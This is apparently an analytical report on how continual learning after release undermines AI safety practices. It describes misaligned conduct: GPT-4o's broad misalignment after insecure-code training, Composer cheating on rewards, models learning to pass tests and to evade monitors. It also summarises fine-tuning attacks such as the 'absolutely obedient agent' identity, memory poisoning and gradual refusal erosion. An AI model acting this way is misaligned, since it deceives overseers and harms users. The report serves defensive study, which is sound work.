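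Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two main objections. The first is that the base model still limits what any program built around it can achieve, so it remains the best place to intervene. They accept that models still matter, but reply that cheap improvements let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the most advanced systems don't improve. The second is that the alternatives are premature, because regulators would struggle to identify the few important systems among thousands, monitoring by cloud companies could violate privacy, and rules for organisations could become box-ticking.

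The proposal is also vague about learning on the job. It recommends monitoring after release but says much depends on how continual learning works in practice. Some of its remedies would move work from model developers to their customers, which would benefit Google DeepMind, itself a developer. Its argument still seems right about written memory. Harvey's agents improved greatly after receiving better notes, and a rule covering only new weights would not have applied to that change.

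### Who is responsible for a learned change

If the support agent learns from the retailer's corrections and starts promising free collection of garden furniture, the retailer is responsible to the shopper. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The retailer may be able to recover its costs from the supplier, depending on their contract.

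An injured user, however, might have a claim against the agent's developer, for example if the agent told a shopper that a tall cabinet didn't need fixing to the wall and it fell on her. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. If another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, that company takes on the manufacturer's liability.

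The AI Act divides responsibility for the hiring tool in a similar way. The supplier remains the provider if it retrains the tool within the limits it assessed. The retailer, as the deployer, must monitor the tool and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer adds staff performance reviews to such a tool and starts using it to judge promotions. That is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, explain known weaknesses and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

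Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier of general-purpose agents can't avoid high-risk duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

The hardest case is a change that nobody chose. Over several months, managers might correct the hiring tool's rankings, each time for a plausible reason, until it learns to mark down people with career breaks. Under the Act, a company becomes the new provider if it "makes" a substantial modification, but whether the managers or the supplier made this one could be disputed. Responsibility is better split between the supplier and the retailer. The supplier should be responsible for the update, because it chose to train on the corrections and could have tested the result. The retailer should be responsible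 for biased corrections and for continuing to use the tool after the pattern became visible. If the retailer runs the training itself, as Nova Forge's customers do, most of the supplier's responsibility moves to the retailer.

Either company will struggle to prove its case without records. Their contract should require a log of whose data went into each update, which tests it passed and who approved it. It should also let the retailer refuse an update or return to an earlier version.

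## Measuring whether later learning undoes safety training

A log showing that an update passed its tests protects the retailer only if those tests could have caught the damage. An update may weaken behaviour that the developer trained before release, such as refusing to give one shopper's address to another. Researchers have repeatedly weakened such behaviour with later training, sometimes using data with nothing harmful in it. Most of them trained small open models in one deliberate round, so their results are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens in products.

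### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

A model uses the same weights to refuse requests as it does to write everything else, so later training can weaken its refusals, just as it can weaken other abilities. Suppose the supplier trains its support agent on 5,000 conversations in which the agent helped a shopper and never refused. This training makes the agent more likely to begin a reply by helping and less likely to begin with "I can't", and the change can extend to requests that it ought to refuse.

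*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a direction in a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) causally influences refusal. If many refusals depend on one direction, a modest change to the weights could weaken them on many subjects at once. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the loss of safety alignment as a structural property of fine-tuning, and adds that research on forgetting has focused on preserving task performance. A model can therefore keep its maths score while its refusals decline.

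*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that two chat models gave harmful answers more often after one pass of training on Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers. The rate of harmful answers to harmful requests, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Adding 250 safety examples to the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 lowered it no further.

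The same researchers wrote ten conversations that gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent". Training on these raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate to 87 percent, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten. Ordinary data contains even less for a filter to flag, yet *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety.

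### How well continual-learning methods protect safety

If the loss of safety is a kind of forgetting, methods that reduce forgetting should also reduce that loss. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested this on LLaMA2-7B. They first trained the model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained an adapter on 5,000 school maths problems. In the poisoned version, they replaced a share of the problems with harmful requests and harmful answers.

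The most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). It stores some harmful prompts x together with z, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. Later training then minimises

loss on the customer's data + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where f(x) stands for the current model's scores and λ sets how strongly training holds them to the old ones. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. It keeps the model's internal state on the customer's own data close to what it was before.

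| Method | Attack success, clean data | 10% harmful data | 20% harmful data | Maths problems solved, clean data | Safe requests refused, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. DER kept it low with only 250 stored examples and a small drop in maths performance. Its larger drawback, shown in the last column, was refusing safe requests that sounded dangerous. A furniture agent with this fault might refuse to explain how to kill woodworm. LwF refused few safe requests but failed abruptly when the share of harmful data doubled. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task, left attack success at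 44.8 percent even on clean data.

Attack success also depended on the kind of task, and was only 6.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews. Alssum and colleagues got similar results for DER on two other small models, but they tested each model after only one round of customer training. A supplier that updates weekly would need DER to work for 52 consecutive rounds a year.

A second round of training can undo earlier safety gains even when it is also meant to improve safety. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) left the weights of Llama-2-7B unchanged and trained a "patch", a block of 50 artificial tokens placed before every input. A patch against toxic language cut the toxic rate on difficult prompts from 100 to 43 percent. When they trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the bias score fell sharply but the toxic rate rose to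 58 percent. Freezing the first patch and adding a second gave a toxic rate of 83 percent, and averaging two separately trained patches gave 100 percent, the same as with no patch.

The toxic rate was 58 percent with or without old toxicity examples mixed into the second round. The bias patch alone appeared to eliminate toxicity only because the model's writing had deteriorated. A safety score can improve when a model breaks, so testers have to check that the answers still make sense.

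### Narrow training with broad effects

Forgetting explains why a model refuses less, but it doesn't easily explain emergent misalignment, in which a model develops new bad behaviour outside the subject of its training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none for the original model, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity.

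*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, which rules out code training in general as the cause. The effect seemed to depend more on what the insecure code implied about its writer than on the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea. Researchers identified a small set of directions in the activations that they associate with a persona, and blocked them throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent of answers to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent.

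Follow-up work has made the effect look easier to hide and less uniform than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 percent.

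In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model behaved badly in 8.7 percent of answers when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but behaved well when the user was bored on a road trip. Later training on 10,000 good conversations did not remove this kind of trigger from models trained on insecure code. The teaching examples that had seemed safe also turned out to have a trigger.

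Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The model's seemingly almost immediate recovery after a few good examples was largely an artefact of differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied between test questions and that activations recorded before the narrow training could help predict which answers would get worse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the updated model with both the original and a copy trained on matching harmless data, so that testers don't blame an update for faults the model already had.

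A supplier might unknowingly train its agent on sabotage if the agent earned rewards by cheating, as Composer did with its broken tool calls. Cursor reported no wider change in Composer's behaviour, and nobody has shown that such minor cheating would cause one.

### Learning lies from a stream of claims

An agent that learns facts from its users can also learn false ones. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) gave three models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights a stream of claims about invented people and real facts. They trained an adapter on the claims in small batches. In the main setting, 30 percent of the new claims were lies.

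Some continual-learning methods select material by surprise, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of a claim, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A lie about a familiar fact is always surprising because the model gives the truth a higher probability. The surprise-driven learner came to assert 84 to 93 percent of all the lies, including nearly every lie about facts it had already learned. When claims were chosen at random, lies made up the same share of the claims learned, about 255 per 1,000. Google's Titans memory also responds to surprise, but it works differently and was not part of the experiment.

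Metales and Grabenheinrich then tried several safeguards:

- A regression test reversed an update if the model got worse on unrelated facts. With a judge that was right 70 percent of the time, lies made up 14.7 percent of what the model learned with the test and 15.3 percent without it. The test mainly stopped the model from learning, because one lie hardly affects answers about anything else.
- A check against the original model's beliefs caught many lies about known facts. It could not tell them from genuine changes to those facts, since both contradict what the model believes.
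- Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, approved only about 1 percent of the lies. It also rejected about half of the true claims, almost exactly those that came without a source.
- A rule that accepted a contradictory claim if a trusted source confirmed it gave the best results, until an attacker planted sources for 30 percent of the lies about known facts. Lies then made up 65 of every 1,000 claims learned, compared with 41 for the judge alone.

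The retailer's policy of free collection within 30 days and a refund rule that a shopper invented both contradict what the furniture agent said on Monday. The agent can't tell which is real by how surprising each one is. It needs to check the retailer's policy document, which shoppers must not be able to edit.

### What happens as an agent accumulates experience

The experiments closest to on-the-job learning test agents that keep written memories. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models save lessons from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites, without changing the models' weights. The attack success rate on one set of harmful web tasks rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

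When the researchers replaced the saved lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed at 38 and 17 percent, so longer inputs were not the cause. The lessons described how to complete tasks but contained little about when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, and safety kept declining in a run of more than 800 steps. Lessons about past refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

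Checking each lesson before saving it helps only partly. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that safeguards halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, while the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5 percent. The check's results matched later results on new tasks only about 56 percent of the time. The worst losses were concentrated in a few agents, so the average could improve while one customer's agent got much worse.

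Eight hundred steps is still far less learning than a system would do in six months at a furniture retailer. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes assistants and coding agents that build up memories over days or weeks. Very few results come from systems that have learned for months. Cursor's published figures for Composer do not cover refusals.

### Arguments that learning could change an agent's goals

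Some researchers worry that a system that learns for long enough could come to pursue different goals, beyond changes in behaviour such as refusing less often. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on learning agents, gives three arguments for how this could happen, all with limited or indirect evidence.

The best-supported way that later learning could undo safety training is unintended generalisation. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards, and some jobs reward bad behaviour. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their hours because they bill by the hour. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow training can have broad effects, and GPT-4o's sycophancy shows that rewards from real users can encourage bad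 behaviour. Neither finding shows that ordinary work would give an agent new goals.

An agent might also revise its objectives. It could notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, reason about which matters more, and settle on a simpler principle that covers both. People do something similar when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. A learning agent could save the conclusion and act on it in later sessions. One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay argues in response that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so an agent may come to question larger ones too. It cites no experiment in which this happened and notes that other researchers disagree about what would trigger such a change.

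The third route is spread through shared memory, since one copy of an agent can influence many others if they all read the same notes. Alex Mallen, whom the essay cites, argues that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread because a copy that has them has a reason to pass them on. The evidence so far is indirect. Some chatbot personas have encouraged users to post prompts that recreate the persona elsewhere, but people still have to post the prompts.

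Learning on the job could also make agents safer. A developer that sees an agent misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could correct it quickly instead of waiting for the next model. The developer could also add a little training on good character before each daily release. If the agent kept its notes in plain language, monitors could read what it had learned. An agent that remembered its past actions could also give a fuller account of them, if it was honest.

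The experiments give this case some support. DER preserved refusals through a round of training, and lessons about past refusals made Zhao's agents safer. But Arif's second patch undid part of the first, and both DER and the refusal lessons made models too cautious. The essay itself says it is unclear whether methods that teach skills well will teach good behaviour equally well. It also says the dangers are all much greater when an agent can drift without limit and nobody can read what it has learned.

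### How many test prompts a small change needs

The losses in most of these experiments were large. Detecting a rise from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, as in a 2023 experiment, takes about 30 prompts per version. A released product is more likely to change by small amounts. If a model broke one of its developer's rules on 0.1 percent of prompts and later updates raised this to 0.2 percent, violations would double from 1,000 to 2,000 a day at a million such prompts a day.

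To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

prompts for each version. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two results. The old version would produce about 24 violations in its test and the new one about 47.

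| Updates | Versions a year | Test prompts a year | Expected false alarms a year if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 52 | 1.2 million | 3 |
| Every five hours | 1,750 | 41 million | 88 |

About half of the false alarms would look like improvements. The figures also assume that the developer compares each version with the original. If the rate doubled gradually over 26 weekly updates, detecting the change by comparing each version with the previous week's would take nearly 11 million prompts per version.

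Pooling results across versions reduces the testing each version needs. A developer that updates every five hours could run 700 prompts on each version and combine a week's results, for a total of about 23,500. This would detect a doubling in the week's average rate of rule-breaking, but it could easily miss one bad version, which would have to break the rule on about 3.5 percent of its prompts to double the average by itself.

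The developer can also stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. Wald's sequential test, on which Metales and Grabenheinrich based their regression test, works this way. Here it takes the original rate of 0.1 percent as known and keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each violation adds ln(0.002/0.001), or 0.69, and each acceptable answer subtracts 0.001. The developer concludes that the rate has doubled if the total reaches 2.77, and that it hasn't if the total falls to −1.56. A version with no violations passes after about 1,560 prompts.

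On average, this test takes about 4,400 prompts if nothing has changed and 4,900 if the rate has doubled. A test of fixed size would take about 8,000 under the same assumptions. The rest of the reduction from 23,500 comes from treating the original rate as known, which requires a very large test before release, and from looking only for increases. If the developer starts a new test for every version, false alarms still accumulate. The developer can instead carry one total across versions, stop it from falling below zero, and set a higher limit for the alarm. Small changes then add up in the total even when no single version looks different.

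All these numbers are for a grader that makes no mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5 percent of acceptable answers, the number of prompts rises from 23,500 to more than 100,000.

More prompts don't help if they are the wrong kind. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the standard questions revealed almost nothing about GPT-4o, while about 30 questions in the style of the training data would have exposed the problem. Some of the tests for the retailer's agent should therefore look like the support cases it learned from.

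## Deciding which safety practices to replace, and by when

A developer can run 23,500 test prompts within hours, but expert attackers, auditors and the people who write safety documents work more slowly. Frequent updates therefore cause much more trouble for the practices that depend on these people than for automated tests.

Stephanie Chan, an AI researcher, updated her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* for talks at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. In her slides, she warns that when models become dynamic, "much of AI evaluation and alignment goes out the window". Many current methods assume a static model, take place before release, and cost too much to repeat continually. Oxford Martin AIGI makes a similar argument and adds that a continually learning system has no natural boundary between versions.

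Both overstate the problem for most of the learning that companies sell now. Composer's weights can change every five hours, but between updates they are an ordinary file that Cursor can copy, test and withdraw. A weekly checkpoint gives the developer even more time. The missing boundary is a difficulty only for live updates, and even then a supplier can save a snapshot. For the other kinds of learning, the difficulty is keeping up with how often the updates arrive.

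### How many versions an outside evaluation spans

A developer that updates its model every five hours produces about 34 checkpoints a week. If outside experts need six weeks to evaluate a model, the developer will release about 200 versions before they finish.

| Update schedule | Versions a week | Versions during a six-week evaluation | Versions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, every five hours | 33.6 | 202 | 1,750 |
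| Shared, weekly | 1 | 6 | 52 |
| Shared, quarterly | 0.08 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 customers' adapters, each weekly | 1,000 | 6,000 | 52,000 |
| 1,000 customers' adapters, each quarterly | 77 | 460 | 4,000 |

Quarterly updates fit the present system because the experts can finish evaluating one version before the next ships. Giving every weekly version a six-week evaluation would require six teams working in parallel, and updates every five hours would require about 200 teams. Chan also imagines every Fortune 500 company having a model that updates every minute, which would produce about 5 million versions a week.

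For a single shared model, these counts exaggerate the problem because neighbouring versions are nearly identical. The invented model whose cyberattack score rises by half a point a week gains the same amount whether its developer ships one update a week or 34 smaller ones. Suppose the developer stops updating once the score is six points above that of the last version outsiders evaluated. The model would reach this limit in 12 weeks. If each evaluation takes six weeks, one team could keep up by starting to evaluate a newer version by week 6 and another every six weeks after that. If the model gained two points a week, the developer would have to stop updating after three weeks, before the team could finish evaluating any newer version.

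This approach doesn't work for 1,000 adapters, because each one learns from a different customer and can go wrong in its own way. If 10 of them are dangerous and evaluators test a random 50, there is a 40 percent chance that the sample includes at least one dangerous adapter. To raise that chance to 90 percent, they would have to test about 200, assuming they recognise every dangerous adapter they test.

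### Evaluation and outside red-teaming

Pre-deployment evaluation assumes that customers will use the version the developer tested. Adapters, shared updates and live updates break this assumption, and written memory weakens it because months of notes can change how an agent behaves. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a developer could generate a test memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to imitate months of cause and effect. In the retailer's memory, for example, a manager's correction might lead to a new refund decision, then a complaint, then another note.

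Suppliers can instead test memories from actual use, if customers agree. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a series of 40 database tasks in which researchers froze an agent's notes after task 30, then ran the last 10 tasks once with the full notes and once with a single entry removed. Comparing the two runs can identify an individual harmful note.

Chan and Oxford Martin AIGI also warn that a model tested repeatedly may learn to pass the tests. A supplier can prevent most of this by testing a copy and keeping those sessions out of training. But the supplier still ships the versions that pass and discards those that fail, and after hundreds of rounds the surviving version may be better at the test than at the job. The supplier therefore needs to replace some of its test questions regularly and keep others secret from the people who run the training.

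Developers should keep the full evaluation for the original model and for occasional reference versions, and run a shorter set of tests on every update in between. Only live updates require a different method, because the model is already answering customers when it changes.

Outside red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, depends on the model staying the same while they work. Adapters change the model during that time, and so do any shared updates that arrive before the experts can finish. Developers should repeat red-teaming on the reference versions and let the experts attack the learning process too. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken a model's refusals. An expert who examines one frozen checkpoint can't find this weakness, because the attack works only if the model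 learns from each question.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", controlled environments in which a system learns over many sessions while evaluators record how its behaviour changes. Testers of the furniture agent could play a thousand shoppers who all insist on the same invented refund rule. The sandboxes are still a proposal. Small differences in experience might also change the system's behaviour so much that evaluators could learn little from a few test runs about how it would behave in others.

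### Safety training and data filtering

Developers normally teach a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of training, after it has acquired most of its abilities. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety measures would lose this "last-mover advantage" if the model kept learning after release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* earlier raised the same concern about alignment research that assumes frozen weights. Chan's slides give an example of someone deliberately undoing earlier training: the researcher Jack Morris turned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI assistant model, back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web text.

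The advantage was never complete, since customers can already fine-tune some models, and they add instructions and tools to nearly all of them. A developer can regain it by ending every update with some safety training. Chan says that alignment by reinforcement learning is too expensive to do repeatedly. This may be true of the full process, but Jackson and colleagues run a smaller round of reinforcement learning on all of Composer's weights as often as every five hours. They train for better coding, so they have shown that a company can afford frequent rounds, but not that short rounds of safety training would work. As described earlier, replaying a few hundred safety examples also preserved refusals through one round of customer training.

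Safety training should therefore continue, with a short round in each update to an adapter or a shared model. Written memory doesn't change the order of training, though bad notes can make an agent less safe. Live updates are the hardest case because they have no final step at which to add safety training.

One possible answer is to protect part of the model from change. Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which people hold the central ones more tightly than those at the edge, and asks whether a model could keep its core values in a module that doesn't change. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) describes a simple version for small image classifiers, with a reserved set of weights, an active set, and checks of new weights against safety and performance standards. A language model is harder to divide, because the same weights produce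 both its refusals and its other behaviour. More precise updates might also help. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests whether a model that can tell from context what task it faces will change its weights in a more targeted way.

Filtering means removing dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, from the training data. It depends on the model having little chance to learn the material later. All four kinds of learning give it more chances, including written memory, since an agent can read a document and save a summary. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites research by O'Brien and colleagues showing that filtering is currently the strongest defence against people who retrain a model to cause harm. A fine-tuning service can scan a customer's whole dataset at once, but an attacker could feed a learning agent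 one innocent-looking item at a time.

In *Perspectives on continual learning*, the survey of safety researchers, one respondent objected that filtering already matters less for agents that can search the web. Two others expected it to remain useful for shaping a model's early concepts and tendencies. Both points seem right, so developers should keep the original filter and add another where the agent learns. For written memory, the new filter can examine what the agent saved. For weight updates it can examine only the training data, but a supplier that updates weekly can look at all of an account's sessions together, which makes it easier to notice an attack spread over several days.

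### System cards, incidents and audits

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, test results and known risks. Chan compares it to a nutrition label. The card relies on the product's contents staying the same, but adapters and shared updates change them directly. Written memory makes the card incomplete, because the card can't describe what each customer's agent has learned.

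Developers should replace the single document with a dated card for each reference version and a public list of later changes. Oxford Martin AIGI suggests that evaluators also state how long their results remain valid. For the invented model, the card could list the cyberattack assessment as valid for 12 weeks or until a six-point gain, whichever comes first.

Incident reproduction and rollback depend on engineers still having the version that caused the harm. Oxford Martin AIGI warns that learning makes it harder to tell whether the original training or a later lesson was responsible. But if the model updates periodically, saved checkpoints can make the cause easier to find. Suppose a model updates every five hours and develops a fault during the year. Engineers can test a version from the middle of the year, discard the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeat. If the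 fault persisted once it appeared, they need to test only 11 of the 1,750 versions to find where it began. They can then examine five hours of training data instead of a full year's.

Storage is not a major obstacle. Saving a 140 GB checkpoint every five hours for a year takes up about 245 terabytes, and saving weekly copies of 1,000 adapters of 84 MB each takes up only 4.4 terabytes. Suppliers should also save each customer's notes, because the right weights alone won't reproduce an answer that depended on a note. All these archives can contain personal data, so the supplier must apply deletion requests to them too.

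Suppliers should therefore keep rollback for written memory, adapters and shared updates. Live updates could create a new version after every answer, which would be too many to save. Suppliers would instead have to save occasional snapshots, record the updates between them, and replay those updates after an incident.

The annual audit of one model should become an audit of the process that produces its updates, with access to any saved version. If a model has frequent shared updates or adapters, the results for one version are unlikely to apply to the rest of the year. Oxford Martin AIGI thinks auditors would need continuous access to the training data, the updates and the current weights. For periodic updates, it may be enough to let auditors choose updates at random from a complete log. If the developer skipped its tests for 5 percent of 1,750 updates, a random sample of 60 would have a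 95 percent chance of including at least one untested update.

### How mature the replacements are

*Tests that gate every update* are already in commercial use at Cursor and Trajectory, but tests for rare safety failures are less developed. One addition that would take little effort is metamorphic testing, which checks relationships that should hold even when the correct answers change. In Chan's example, traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them equally by day and by night. Likewise, the furniture retailer may shorten its returns period, but changing only a shopper's name should never change the agent's decision. Chan says researchers have not yet applied such tests to continual learning and that the tests are probably not enough.

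*Limits on total change* stop a product from moving too far from its last fully evaluated version. Developers could adopt simple limits on changes in test scores and refusal rates now, because checking them only requires running the same tests on both versions. Oxford Martin AIGI proposes that crossing a limit automatically trigger a new evaluation. Formal limits on changes to the weights are still at the research stage.

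*Monitoring in use* checks a system's inputs, outputs or internal activity while it works, to catch problems that arise after release. Developers already do this with frozen models. Chan notes that probes, which read a model's activations, perform about as well as monitors built from language models and cost far less. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that developers calibrate monitors on the released version, so a monitor may raise false alarms or miss new failures once the model has changed. The supplier should therefore also test the monitor after each update. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that failures caught by monitoring could improve later training, but describes continual learning for large agents as a mostly open problem. If a supplier trains on a monitor's findings, it should keep a separate monitor out of training, because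 the agent might otherwise learn to avoid detection.

*Update logs* for periodic updates need only ordinary engineering. For written memory, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording what an agent writes, which entries conflict, what feedback it receives and when its tools or rules change. Evaluators would ask the agent the same test questions at intervals to see when its behaviour changed and which entries came just before. A log of weight updates is less informative because it shows which data the supplier used but not what the model learned from them.

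Two more ambitious ideas are much further from use. Pacchiardi and colleagues want monitors that forecast how a system's behaviour will develop. Oxford Martin AIGI wants tools that check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, but no mature ones exist yet. If engineers knew, for example, that 50 particular features produced a model's refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of running thousands of prompts.

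### What the two update guarantees cover

The method in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, described earlier, guarantees that a chosen measure of failure stays below a limit δ. Because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate failure from a sample of N examples, they leave a safety margin. For a measure between 0 and 1, one version of the rule requires the estimated rate to be no higher than

δ − √( ln(1/β) / 2N ),

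where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 examples and β at 1 percent, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. That is acceptable for a promise of 90 percent accuracy. But if a model breaks a rule on 0.1 percent of prompts and the developer wants to guarantee a rate below 0.2 percent, this formula requires about 2.3 million examples. Tighter formulas for rare events would need fewer.

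The experiments were also much simpler than updating a chatbot. In the text tests, the researchers froze the language models and trained only one small layer that classified their outputs. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, and the early layers of a very deep network may have almost no room to change.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method with a different guarantee, that a supplier can always recover the released file. Companies often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, multiplied by a scale. If three neighbouring values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, anything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so training can move a weight from 0.2 to 0.23 and rounding will restore it. The method keeps every weight within such a range and stores the changes in a separate file. Published models trained this way learned 83 to 99 percent of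 a set of real facts. Rounding restored the released values in every run except two long ones, in each of which one weight out of 1.4 billion left its range.

The updated model is still a different model, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that earlier safety tests apply to it. In an experiment that shows why, they took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and forced every weight back into its permitted range. The weights then passed the check, but the model could no longer predict text at all. A formula for estimating how much an update would change the model's behaviour also underestimated the change by a factor of up to 383.

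The room for learning also runs out. In four series of updates to a model with 1.7 billion weights, the researchers estimated that the model could learn at most 2.3 to 3.4 times as much from all the updates together as from the first. After that, updates still pass the check, but the model learns very little from them. Rounding the weights again makes more room, but it also creates a new file to evaluate. A supplier can also return to the original by detaching an adapter. The advantage of in-cell learning is that it caused less forgetting than a detachable adapter in all 16 runs that allowed a comparison.

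A supplier could use the first method to protect a few measurable properties and the second to make rollback exact, but it would still need to test each updated model's behaviour.

### When each replacement has to be ready

The arrival dates below are the ranges given earlier for frontier developers' general models. The building times are judgements of how long a well-funded organisation would take if it started at the end of 2026.

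| Practice | Kind of learning that breaks it | Expected arrival | Replacement or addition, and time to build it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Written memory weakens it; adapters and shared updates break it | Memory now; weight updates 2027–2029 | Tests with real memories and for every update: 6–12 months | Developers, with customers' permission to use their notes |
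| Outside red-teaming | Adapters; shared updates more often than every six weeks | 2027–2029 | Repeated access to reference versions and attacks on learning: 12–18 months | Developers and outside evaluators |
| System cards | Written memory makes them incomplete; adapters and shared updates break them | Memory now; weight updates 2027–2029 | Dated cards and a list of changes: 3–6 months | Developers |
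| Safety training as the last step | Adapters and shared updates, then live updates | 2027–2029; live 2029–2033 | Short rounds that still work after dozens of updates: 1–2 years | Developers' research teams |
| Filtering of training data | All four kinds, beginning with written memory | Memory now; others 2027–2033 | Filters on saved notes: 6–12 months; on data for weight updates: 1–2 years | Developers, and customers who control a memory |
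| Incident reproduction and rollback | Unlogged memory; live updates | Memory now; live 2029–2033 | Logs and saved versions: 3–6 months; replay of live updates: 1–2 years | Suppliers, with customers requiring it by contract |
| Audits | Adapters and frequent shared updates | 2027–2029 | Audits of the update process: 1–2 years | Regulators, auditors and developers |

A replacement safety practice is already late if work started now would not finish before the kind of learning it has to handle arrives. Agents with written memory are already on sale, so the replacements they require are late wherever a supplier lacks them. These replacements, which are among the quickest to build, include tests of agents with accumulated notes, filters on what agents save, and logs detailed enough to reproduce an old answer. The furniture retailer can help by refusing to renew its contract unless the supplier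 provides the logs.

The most serious delay is in repeated safety training. Smaller companies already sell customer-specific updates, and these could reach general models in 2027, but researchers may need until the end of 2028 to show that a model still refuses harmful requests after a year of weekly updates. Until there is better evidence, suppliers should limit how much each adapter can differ from a tested version and rely less on safety training done only once.

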